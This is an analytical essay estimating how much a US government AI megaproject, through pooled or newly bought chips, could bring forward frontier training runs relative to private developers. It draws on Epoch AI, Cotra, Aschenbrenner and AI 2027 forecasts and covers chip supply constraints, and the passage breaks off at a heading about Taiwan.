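Most of the difference comes from the starting point. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs of 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released that July. At 4x a year, compute would take just over six years to grow that much, reaching the projected level in about September 2030, 2.7 years after the end of 2027.

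But private developers increased compute faster than the projected 4x a year. Grok 3 used ten times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B and came out seven months later, whereas a tenfold increase should have taken 20 months at the projected rate. This put the industry about 13 months ahead of the 2024 projection before any government project existed. Subtracting those 13 months from 2.7 years leaves the 1.6 years in the table.

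The 2024 study also examined what would be feasible by 2030, without claiming that 2030 was the earliest possible date. A project that achieved the same thing sooner might therefore be no faster than private companies could have been.

### What a later start costs

All of these figures are for a project that starts spending in 2025. No such project existed in late 2026, so the three years of spending could hardly begin before 2027.

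In the budget calculation, each year of delay reduces the acceleration by 0.8 years. Chips improve, so the same money buys 30% more computing power after a year, but private training runs grow about fourfold in that time. The project's compute multiplier therefore falls by a factor of 4 / 1.3, or about 3.1, for each year of delay.

If the government spends $265 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP in 2026, from 2027 to 2029, and chips improve for two more years, it would be able to pay for a training run of about 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029. Private runs would reach 3.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by then if they keep growing 4x a year from Grok 3, or 10³⁰ at 5x. A project that used only the chips it bought would be behind the leading company. It would get ahead only if it took over other owners' chips or private growth slowed.

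Growth in private training runs may well slow, because the runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. According to *AI in 2030*, a single frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity in 2025, and that capacity was growing 2.3x a year. If runs kept growing 4x a year, the largest would occupy a sixth of the world's AI chips by early 2029, which is more than most companies could devote to one model. A project that could use everyone's chips would reach that limit later, so its gain would be larger than the formula gives with a constant growth rate.

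### The missing baseline

The formula depends on the size of the largest private training run, which nobody outside the companies knows for 2026 because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training compute of their leading models. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute had grown 4x to 5x a year from Grok 3, the largest run by September 2026 would be seven to ten times the size of Grok 4's.

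Outsiders can sometimes work out a model's training compute from its size and the amount of data it learned from. When companies disclose neither, outsiders have to use cruder methods. For example, Epoch AI inferred the compute behind Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from its benchmark scores and marked the estimate as low-precision. This method is risky for measuring progress in compute, because a developer with better algorithms can get the same score with a smaller run.

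Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents the best new data, which are estimates of the total computing capacity available to five leading developers. The total covers research, training and serving customers, so it cannot be used to work out how much computing went into any one model. For example, a company could double its chips and use all the new ones for experiments.

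Something like that seems to have happened in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers used a lot of compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to long, expensive runs. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, but it did not seem much better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

The missing figures could change the estimate in either direction. If no developer had exceeded Grok 4 by September 2026, and growth of 4x a year then resumed, private runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the start of 2031. A project that reached that scale by the end of 2027 would be three years ahead. If a company had instead secretly completed a run of 10²⁸ FLOP by September 2026, the project would be less than a year ahead.

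The three-year gain would probably be less valuable than it sounds. If companies with plenty of chips have chosen not to train larger models, they presumably expect more progress from using the chips in other ways. A government that trained a much larger model anyway would lead in model size, which its competitors had stopped trying to maximise.

Another approach compares total chips instead of training runs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which does not assume a megaproject, projects 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide in December 2027, with the two or three leading companies each using 15–20 million. Berg and Ho's project would have 27 million. That is a compute multiplier of at most 1.8, or an acceleration of about five months if compute grows 4x a year.

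That comparison is too pessimistic about the project, because it combines a high forecast of the world's chip supply with a lower forecast of the chips the project could collect. If the world had 100 million H100-equivalents, the United States would have more chips for the project to use. An estimate of acceleration should take the project's compute and the leading company's compute from the same forecast. Berg and Ho don't do this explicitly, since they estimate the project's compute from hardware sales and compare it with a schedule for training runs.

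### Cotra's spending cap

Other well-known forecasts refer to the Manhattan Project but use it for different purposes. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and then how much compute a developer could afford for the largest training run in each year.

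Cotra assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest country, according to Epoch AI's summary of her report. She cited megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project to support the cap. In her model, spending eventually reaches the scale of a megaproject through ordinary growth. She did not estimate how much sooner AI would arrive if a government paid for it early.

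Her cap can still give a rough estimate of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when the most expensive training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the recent trend gave 2032, while the author's best guess, which allowed for slower growth, was 2040. A government willing to pay that much in 2025 would have been seven years ahead of the trend and 15 years ahead of the best guess.

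These gains are far larger than Berg and Ho's estimate of two years, mainly because spending grows slowly in the baseline. The best guess was that a run would cost $380 million in 2025 and that the cost would then grow by about 1.6x a year. At that rate, doubling spending brings a run forward by about 18 months.

A $233 billion run would also need more than an Apollo-sized budget, because the 2023 estimate charges each run only for the share of the hardware's life that it uses. The estimate assumes that chips last two years, so a 100-day run would use about 14% of their life and require about $1.7 trillion of chips. *AI in 2030* instead gives the full price of the equipment. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will need clusters costing about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP, while each model would cost billions to develop.

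Cotra came close on both spending growth and chip prices, according to Astral Codex Ten. Her central forecast of around 2050 now looks too late mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was around 200%. Berg and Ho's calculation has no term for algorithms. It estimates when a training run of a certain size could happen, not whether that run would produce AGI.

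### Aschenbrenner's clusters

Aschenbrenner projected the size of the largest training cluster, meaning the set of chips that work together on one model. In Situational Awareness' *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he started from the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022. He then extended a trend of half an order of magnitude a year, or a tenfold increase every two years:

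| Approximate year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions of dollars |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions |
| 2030 | 100 million | More than $1 trillion |

He priced an H100 at about $25,000 and doubled that to cover the rest of the cluster, which gives $50,000 per chip. Berg and Ho's factors imply about $56,000, so the two estimates differ little in cost per chip.

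The table shows where private investment was already heading, and Aschenbrenner calls it a rough back-of-the-envelope calculation. He found the peak budgets of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program surprisingly small, and expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. He thought the trillion-dollar cluster might require a national consortium, but AGI would probably need a cluster costing about $100 billion or less. None of this is an estimate of how many years sooner AGI would arrive with a government project.

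His trend can serve as another baseline, though. It reaches 27 million H100-equivalents in mid-2029. Berg and Ho's project would have that many by the end of 2027, about a year and a half ahead of the trend. This is close to the 1.6-year estimate based on Grok 3, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both baselines extend the growth in compute at leading companies over the same period.

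Berg and Ho say that their newer data allow a model about ten times as large as Aschenbrenner estimated for a 2028 data centre. More chips account for only a factor of 2.7 (27 million against his 10 million). Using 8-bit numbers accounts for another factor of two, but private companies can also do that, so the tenfold difference doesn't measure how much a government would add.

### Epoch's study of scaling to 2030

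The 2024 study by Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It examined four possible limits and estimated the largest run that each would allow:

| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
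| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The limit in the last row exists because some training steps must wait for earlier ones to finish, so adding chips eventually stops making a run faster. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power would probably be the first limit, followed by chips.

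This feasibility estimate assumes that companies are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars and does not forecast whether they will. It also doesn't include a government project, so it provides no comparison of timelines with and without one. A megaproject could bring AGI forward by removing one of these limits only if that limit would otherwise have constrained private developers.

The study also allowed longer training runs than the 100 days Berg and Ho assumed. It covered runs of two to nine months and projected that the typical length would triple by 2030. If their project ran 27 million H100-equivalents for nine months, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But to finish by the end of 2027, it would need all its chips by the end of March that year, before it had made most of its final year's purchases.

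### What Berg and Ho leave out

Berg and Ho present their estimate as an account of what a project could do, not as a prediction or a recommendation. They assume ample money and political support and concentrate on physical limits, of which they examine only electricity in detail. They conclude that the United States could supply the 7.4 gigawatts the project needs with little delay relative to the time needed to get the chips.

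They also point out that a government might start such a project because of a war, perhaps over Taiwan. Nvidia would then be less likely to deliver the chips, although the government would have a stronger reason to push ahead. An invasion could therefore make the estimate far too optimistic even if all the arithmetic were right. But it would also slow private developers, so the acceleration would fall by less than the project's compute.

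Their other main reservation is that extra money cannot easily speed up some of the work. Before a very large training run, developers carry out smaller ones to find problems that appear only at scale. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. The project they describe would have to increase training compute 500-fold in less than three years. The increase from GPT-4 to Grok 3 was only 19-fold and took almost two years.

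## How much would pooling existing compute add?

Pooling every AI chip in the United States at the end of 2025 would have given one project six to seven times the compute of OpenAI, the largest user. By the end of 2026 the multiple is probably closer to four, because OpenAI's compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of chips. Four times the compute would put the project about a year ahead if private training runs grow 4x a year. A project that left most other companies' cloud contracts in place would gain somewhat less.

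Pooling is probably the fastest way to get more compute because the chips are already installed and powered, so putting them to a new use takes only contracts and software. Companies already rent compute to each other. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had agreed by May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

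Berg and Ho attribute a one-year speedup to consolidation, based on their claim that it would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five. They give no calculation for this figure. The claim assumes that the project would put the same fraction of its chips into its largest training run as a private developer does. This is much more cautious than their headline estimate, which assumes that all 27 million H100-equivalents would be used for one run.

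### The sum with newer data

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of them were running. In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how many the five largest American developers were using:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
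| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total. Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the rest, but likely users include smaller language-model developers, companies running open-weight models, recommendation systems, and models for video, biology and robotics.

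Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If 72% of the 16 million chips are in the United States, that is 11.5 million, or 6.6 times OpenAI's fleet. If installation takes two quarters instead of one, the multiple falls to about five. Berg and Ho's figure therefore looks low for that date, unless they had already allowed for chips the project couldn't get.

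Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These aren't the same chips as the 70-odd percent located in the United States, because the five companies keep some of theirs abroad and other companies own chips in the country. But a government could reach most of the pool by dealing with these five companies.

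### The 27 million mark

Berg and Ho expected an American project to have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Worldwide sales had passed that number by mid-2026, and American sales probably passed it soon after.

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the same research, gives that year as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. About 12 million chips had been sold by the start of that period, so the total at the end would be 31 million, with 22 million in the United States. At the same pace, American purchases would have reached 27 million around September 2026, and the chips would be running around December, a year ahead of Berg and Ho's date.

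*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, summer 2026) gives a lower count of about 20 million AI chips in data centres, doubling roughly every nine months. This matches Epoch AI's total for the end of 2025, so it may be an older count. Even if it was current, the United States would pass 27 million chips in the spring of 2027.

AI chip sales show no clear sign of stalling. Josh You and a co-author found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which is more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had nine months earlier.

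These totals are based on the chips' rated specifications, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, though there are probably few. More importantly, having 27 million chips early doesn't make pooling more effective, because the leading developer also has more chips than Berg and Ho would have expected.

### Why the multiplier is shrinking

OpenAI's fleet grew 4.5-fold during 2025, from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, while the world's stock tripled. The American pool would therefore have been about ten times the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, compared with 6.6 times at the end of 2025.

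Outside forecasts of data-centre capacity imply another fourfold increase by the end of 2026, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents. If sales kept growing at Li's rate, about 28 million would be running in the United States. The multiplier would then be about four, so Berg and Ho's range fits late 2026 better than the year they published it.

In Epoch AI's illustration of how compute could become more concentrated, the two largest developers start with 20% of the world's compute between them. Their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their combined share reaches 40% in about 2.5 years and roughly 80% within five.

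If the two are equally large and the American share stays at 72%, the pool is 7.2 times the leader's compute at the start and 3.6 times after 2.5 years. Each doubling of the leader's share reduces the acceleration by half a year. By the time the two have 80%, they must also be using chips outside the United States, and merging them would only double the leader's compute.

The decline in years may be gentler than that. Once the leaders have most of the world's chips, they can't keep quadrupling their compute each year, and with slower growth, the same multiplier represents more time. If the leader's compute grew only 2.6x a year, a doubling would equal almost nine months of growth.

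### What developers use their compute for

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI. R&D had a larger share in 2024, when most R&D compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

*Compute Forecast*, which AI 2027 published in April 2025, has a different split for a leading developer:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
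|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI systems that do research | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The two accounts differ sharply on experiments in 2024. Some of the gap could come from definitions, since a large trial run might count as either training or an experiment. AI 2027 describes its breakdown as a best guess, so Epoch AI's is probably the better guide to the past.

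If the project and the leading company divide their chips in the same way, four times the compute means four times as much for each use. But a government doesn't need revenue from chatbots. If it moved the half of OpenAI's fleet that serves users to research, research compute would double without any pooling. Doing the same at all five developers would give the project about 6.1 million H100-equivalents for research. That is seven times what OpenAI had for research in 2025, which on paper is a gain of 1.4 years.

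### What the project could not take cheaply

Doing that would cut off OpenAI's roughly one billion users and the income that pays for the chips. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. Taking nearly any chip away from serving users would therefore mean turning away someone willing to pay for it.

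A project could reduce the damage by choosing carefully which chips to take. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips accounted for about 73% of the world's estimated capacity for serving AI agents in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak compute. If the project left the Blackwells with customers and took the other half of the compute, customers would lose only about a quarter of the serving capacity. The real trade-off would be less clear-cut, since in a test with one model, a Blackwell system managed about half the throughput that the estimate predicted.

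Contracts are another obstacle. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts. A project that absorbed both developers could take over their leases, but it would not automatically get the chips that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. Taking over DeepMind presents a similar problem, because Google rents out or uses elsewhere much of the compute it owns, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

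The other 5.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States are harder to get because they serve many separate customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024, or $17,000 a year. At that price, renting all 5.4 million would cost about $92 billion a year, not including any compensation for the customers who lost them. Pooling the whole country's chips would therefore use most of a Manhattan Project-sized budget.

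| Pool at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Multiple of OpenAI's fleet | Years gained at 4x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five largest developers | 6.1 million | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| The five and half of the other American chips | 8.8 million | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| All American chips | 11.5 million | 6.6 | 1.4 |

The table simplifies by counting all of the five developers' chips as American. The first row accounts for most of the gain. The remaining chips add at most half a year, and they are the most expensive and disruptive to collect.

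Chips also come in incompatible families. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of total compute, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. Mixing them in one training run would be awkward because they need different software and run at different speeds. But Nvidia's chips alone would give the American pool about 7 million H100-equivalents, four times OpenAI's fleet, and the project could use the other chips for experiments and serving. Anthropic already works with all three families, so the project could manage the incompatibility with some inconvenience.

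The bigger problem for a single giant training run is that the compute is spread across many sites. The largest known data centre in mid-2026, which Amazon operates for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is 3% of the American total. Pooling would not enlarge this site, which Anthropic already uses. To train a much bigger model, the project would have to link distant sites and keep their copies of the model synchronised throughout the run.

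Experiments are far easier to split across sites than a single large training run, because each site can work on its own. A pooled project could therefore run several times as many experiments soon after it got the chips, but it might need much longer to complete a training run several times as large. Meanwhile, private developers would be getting bigger sites anyway. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

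### Consolidation in AI 2027

AI 2027 predicts that private companies will do much of the consolidating themselves. It forecasts that the leading company's share of world compute will rise from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. That company's compute would grow about 3.4x a year, with the world's stock growing 2.25x and the company's share growing 1.5x. The forecast of world supply has held up well so far. It projected 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, close to what Li's growth rate implies.

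In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenAI leads in 2027 with 20% of the world's compute. Google's AGI work has 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11%, Meta's AGI work 6% and everyone else in the United States 11%. Together they would have 3.8 times OpenAI's compute, so pooling would still be worth about a year. The multiplier falls less than in Epoch AI's illustration because several rivals grow alongside the leader. Pooling five developers with equal shares would give a project five times the compute of any one of them, even if they already used every chip in the country.

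In the forecast, China consolidates its compute more completely, keeping roughly 12% of the world's total but directing it towards a single national effort. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a very wide margin of error. If that's right, pooling all of it would produce a project only 1.6 times the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

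The American government does intervene in one of the two endings of AI 2027, the scenario that the forecast accompanies. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the trailing American companies' AGI projects and sell most of their compute to the leader, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. This multiplies the leader's compute by 2.5, equivalent to about eight months of growth at 4x a year.

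### What the Defense Production Act would allow

The act would support part of that plan. Besides the priority power, it gives the president an allocation power to direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities for national defence. A government could plausibly use the priority power to get cloud capacity ahead of other customers. It would have to pay, but the act protects a supplier from damages if obeying an order makes it break another contract. That would remove much of the legal risk for a cloud company that turned existing customers away.

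Developers could also pool their compute willingly. The act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved.

Berg and Ho rely on the act for the power to requisition, but Congress let its original requisition powers lapse in 1953. The priority and allocation powers don't transfer ownership of a data centre, and they don't plainly allow the government to demand a company's trained models or order it to stop its research. Before using them to control the general civilian market for a material, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption.

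Courts have not settled how far any of this extends to AI compute. In the best-known precedent, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a new law for AI, but the Constitution would then require the government to compensate the owners. A company could also sue, and a year in court would delay the project by about as much time as pooling was supposed to save.

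## Could extra money buy more chips?

Once a project has pooled the existing chips, it can grow only by getting new ones. An extra $250 billion a year would buy many, but in the first year or so most would otherwise have gone to other companies. The makers of memory and advanced packaging already sell nearly everything they can produce. New equipment takes most of a year to arrive and new factories take several years, so the money would probably raise world chip output by less than 10% in its first year.

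### Making an AI chip

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic, for nearly every leading AI chip. It prints transistors onto silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory dies. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a packaging method called CoWoS. The short connections in that layer carry data to the logic fast enough to keep it working.

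A chip needs all three, so the scarcest one limits output.

| Stage | Recent scale | Growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million for chips shipped in 2025 | TSMC's newest process to more than double in 2027 | About 16 weeks from wafer to shipment; years for a new factory |
| CoWoS packaging | Over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 | Target of 227,000 a month in 2027 | About 8 weeks from packaging to shipment; 7–9 months or more for new equipment |
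| HBM | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | Up from $18 billion in 2024 | At least 8 weeks before shipment, but suppliers are sold out |

Until recently, logic was the easiest part to get. The four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI. The remaining logic wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A chip designer that wanted more could outbid a phone maker instead of waiting for a new factory.

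Buying more chips is getting harder as Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Apple and others also want. By the third quarter of 2026, TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and CoWoS capacity, and was shifting some of its 3-nanometre production to Amazon's chip unit (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). At a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked that he had no more wafers to share with his customers. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, joined him on stage a few minutes later and asked for more (Mint, *‘No more wafers’*).

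Packaging has been a bottleneck before. TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. The table's figures for 2026 and 2027 come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, cites market talk of a slightly lower figure for 2027. Even the higher figure may not meet demand. The research firm DIGITIMES expects TSMC's customers to need an average of 180,000 wafers a month in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises steadily from 106,000 to 227,000 over the year, it will average only about 167,000.

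Other companies will do some of the packaging. DIGITIMES expects demand for similar packaging at ASE and Amkor to reach 5.5 times its 2026 level, mostly for server processors that no longer fit into TSMC's schedule. Amazon and Google also plan to use Intel's packaging for some of their chips.

TSMC can't expand much faster by paying more for equipment. Delivery times for packaging tools have reportedly stretched from three to six months to as long as eight, and TSMC has stopped haggling over prices so it can get its orders in. Chips also have to pass tests before they ship. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, so a factory needs more testing machines even to ship the same number of chips.

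Memory has been the tightest constraint since 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) have effectively sold out and that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Newer chips worsen the shortage because each one uses more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its H200. Even Nvidia, which has the world's largest HBM allocation, is cutting the memory in its 2027 flagship chip because of the shortage.

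Making advanced logic also requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the smallest features. Memory makers use these machines too, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Some big customers have reportedly offered to buy EUV machines for SK Hynix. If a machine would otherwise have gone to TSMC, buying it for SK Hynix shifts capacity from logic to memory. Total capacity rises only if ASML builds more machines.

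### How fast output is already growing

The megaproject would add to an output of computing power that already grows about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7x in 2025. Demand has grown even faster, so rental prices rose by about 30% in 2026. In June, Wei called the year's growth in demand "insane" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Much of the growth in computing power comes from better chips rather than more of them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and will produce 5.9 million in 2026, or 31% more. If Nvidia's total computing output grows 2.5x, the average chip must be about 1.9 times as powerful as a year earlier. A government can pay for more packaging lines, but it can't easily get a chip that Nvidia is designing for 2028 into production a year early.

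Larger packages also take up some of the new capacity. TSMC plans to increase the maximum package area by about 70% between 2026 and 2027, then by almost 50% in 2028. Twice as many packaging wafers will therefore produce fewer than twice as many of the largest chips, though each will be more powerful.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026 and nearly 100 million in 2028. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that one developer might be able to use 100 million H100-equivalents for a training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Private companies may be on course to get close to that without a megaproject.

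### What an extra $250 billion would do

The effect of new money depends on the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, for example, a 10% higher price raises chip output by about 5%.

Suppose output is proportional to the price raised to the power e, where e is the elasticity. Spending equals price times output, so it is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 + e. Combining the two gives:

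new output / old output = (new spending / old spending)^(e / (1 + e))

Total AI capex is about $1 trillion a year, so adding $250 billion would multiply spending by 1.25. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, chip output would rise by a factor of 1.25^(1/3), or about 8%. With an elasticity of 2, it would rise by a factor of 1.25^(2/3), or about 16%.

| Elasticity | Rise in output | Rise in price | Chips other buyers lose | Share of the project's chips that are additional |
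|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% | 20% | None |
| 0.5 | 8% | 16% | 14% | 36% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 11% | 53% |
| 2 | 16% | 8% | 7% | 69% |

The project gets a fifth of the chips in every row, because it does a fifth of the spending. At an elasticity of 0.5, nearly two thirds of its chips come from outbidding other buyers. At an elasticity of 2, more than two thirds are chips that nobody would have made otherwise.

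This calculation makes several assumptions:

- other buyers spend the same $1 trillion as before;
- everyone pays the same price;
- chips take the same share of spending as before;
- the elasticity is the same at every level of output.

If companies raise their budgets to protect their own plans, prices rise further and the project gets fewer chips. If they cut their budgets instead, the project gets more chips, but the total rises by less than the table shows.

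The elasticity depends on how much time suppliers have to respond. In the first six months it is probably close to zero for packaging and memory, because suppliers are running at full capacity and new tools haven't arrived. Over two or three years it could be well above 1. A crude calculation for packaging gives about 4 if TSMC raises its CoWoS price by the reported 20% while expanding from 106,000 to 227,000 wafers a month. That estimate is unreliable because TSMC had been planning to expand before the price increase, and its customers might have paid much more than 20% extra.

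TSMC allocates wafers among its customers rather than auctioning them to the highest bidder, and customers who want more than their allocation may have to pay a premium. Tom's Hardware reports that this could raise some costs by as much as 25%. A new buyer with a lot of money could therefore find that TSMC and Nvidia had already promised most of their output to other customers.

At a growth rate of 2.5x a year, an 8% rise in output equals only about a month of growth, and a 16% rise equals about two months. The project's own gain could be larger because its purchases would all go to a single developer. Nvidia makes somewhat over 60% of the world's AI computing power, so its 23 million H100-equivalents imply a world total of about 35 million in 2026. A $250 billion project would get seven or eight million H100-equivalents. OpenAI will probably have about as many at the end of 2026, so one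 year's purchases would put the project level with the leading developer but hardly ahead of it.

### Priority orders and purchase guarantees

A priority order under the Defense Production Act would only reallocate chips. If the project used one to take a third of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would get 7.7 million H100-equivalents that would otherwise go to other buyers. The act gives the US government no comparable power over TSMC's factories in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea, so the order would have to work through American companies' existing contracts.

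Stopping exports to China would free only a small share of Nvidia's output. A January 2026 rule caps H200 sales to China at half of cumulative American sales. The H200 is an older Nvidia chip with about the same computing power as an H100. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that shipments could reach a million chips, which would be about 4% of Nvidia's computing output in 2026.

A government guarantee to buy the output of new memory factories for several years could increase the total supply of chips. Memory makers may build less capacity than their customers want because they could be left with idle factories if the boom ends. The guarantee would shift that risk to taxpayers.

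A megaproject could afford a very large guarantee. The four big American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, only 40% of a Manhattan-sized annual budget. Paying for memory lines and packaging tools would increase the supply of chips more than spending the same money on finished Nvidia chips, whose price includes Nvidia's profit. However, customers have already offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, so a government guarantee would add only the lines that neither SK Hynix nor its customers would have risked money on.

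The extra capacity would also take time. If the government ordered packaging tools in January 2027, they would probably arrive between August and October, and chips from the new lines couldn't ship before around the end of the year. Even a fairly modest contract for part of the process takes longer. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make the wiring layers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, with production increasing in the first half of 2028.

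Wafer factories take the longest to build. TSMC announced its Arizona site in 2020 and expects the second factory there to start mass production in the third quarter of 2027. It has nearly 20 factory projects under way around the world, including 3-nanometre plants in Tainan due in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). A government that paid for another factory in 2027 might get wafers from it around 2030.

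More money for factories would also make equipment scarcer. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated. If the government paid Intel or Samsung to expand at the same time, they would order many of the same machines as TSMC. Unless the toolmakers expanded too, delays at other factories would offset some of the gain from a new American factory.

Even so, chips that arrive in 2029 or 2030 could be more useful than the same number today. By then the leading developers may use most of the world's chips, so their compute could grow only as fast as total chip output. Epoch AI estimates that keeping their compute growing 4x a year would then require capex to more than double every year. A guarantee signed in 2027 might add little until the extra chips arrive, but it could then directly speed up frontier development if nobody had reached AGI yet.

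### If Taiwan's factories stopped

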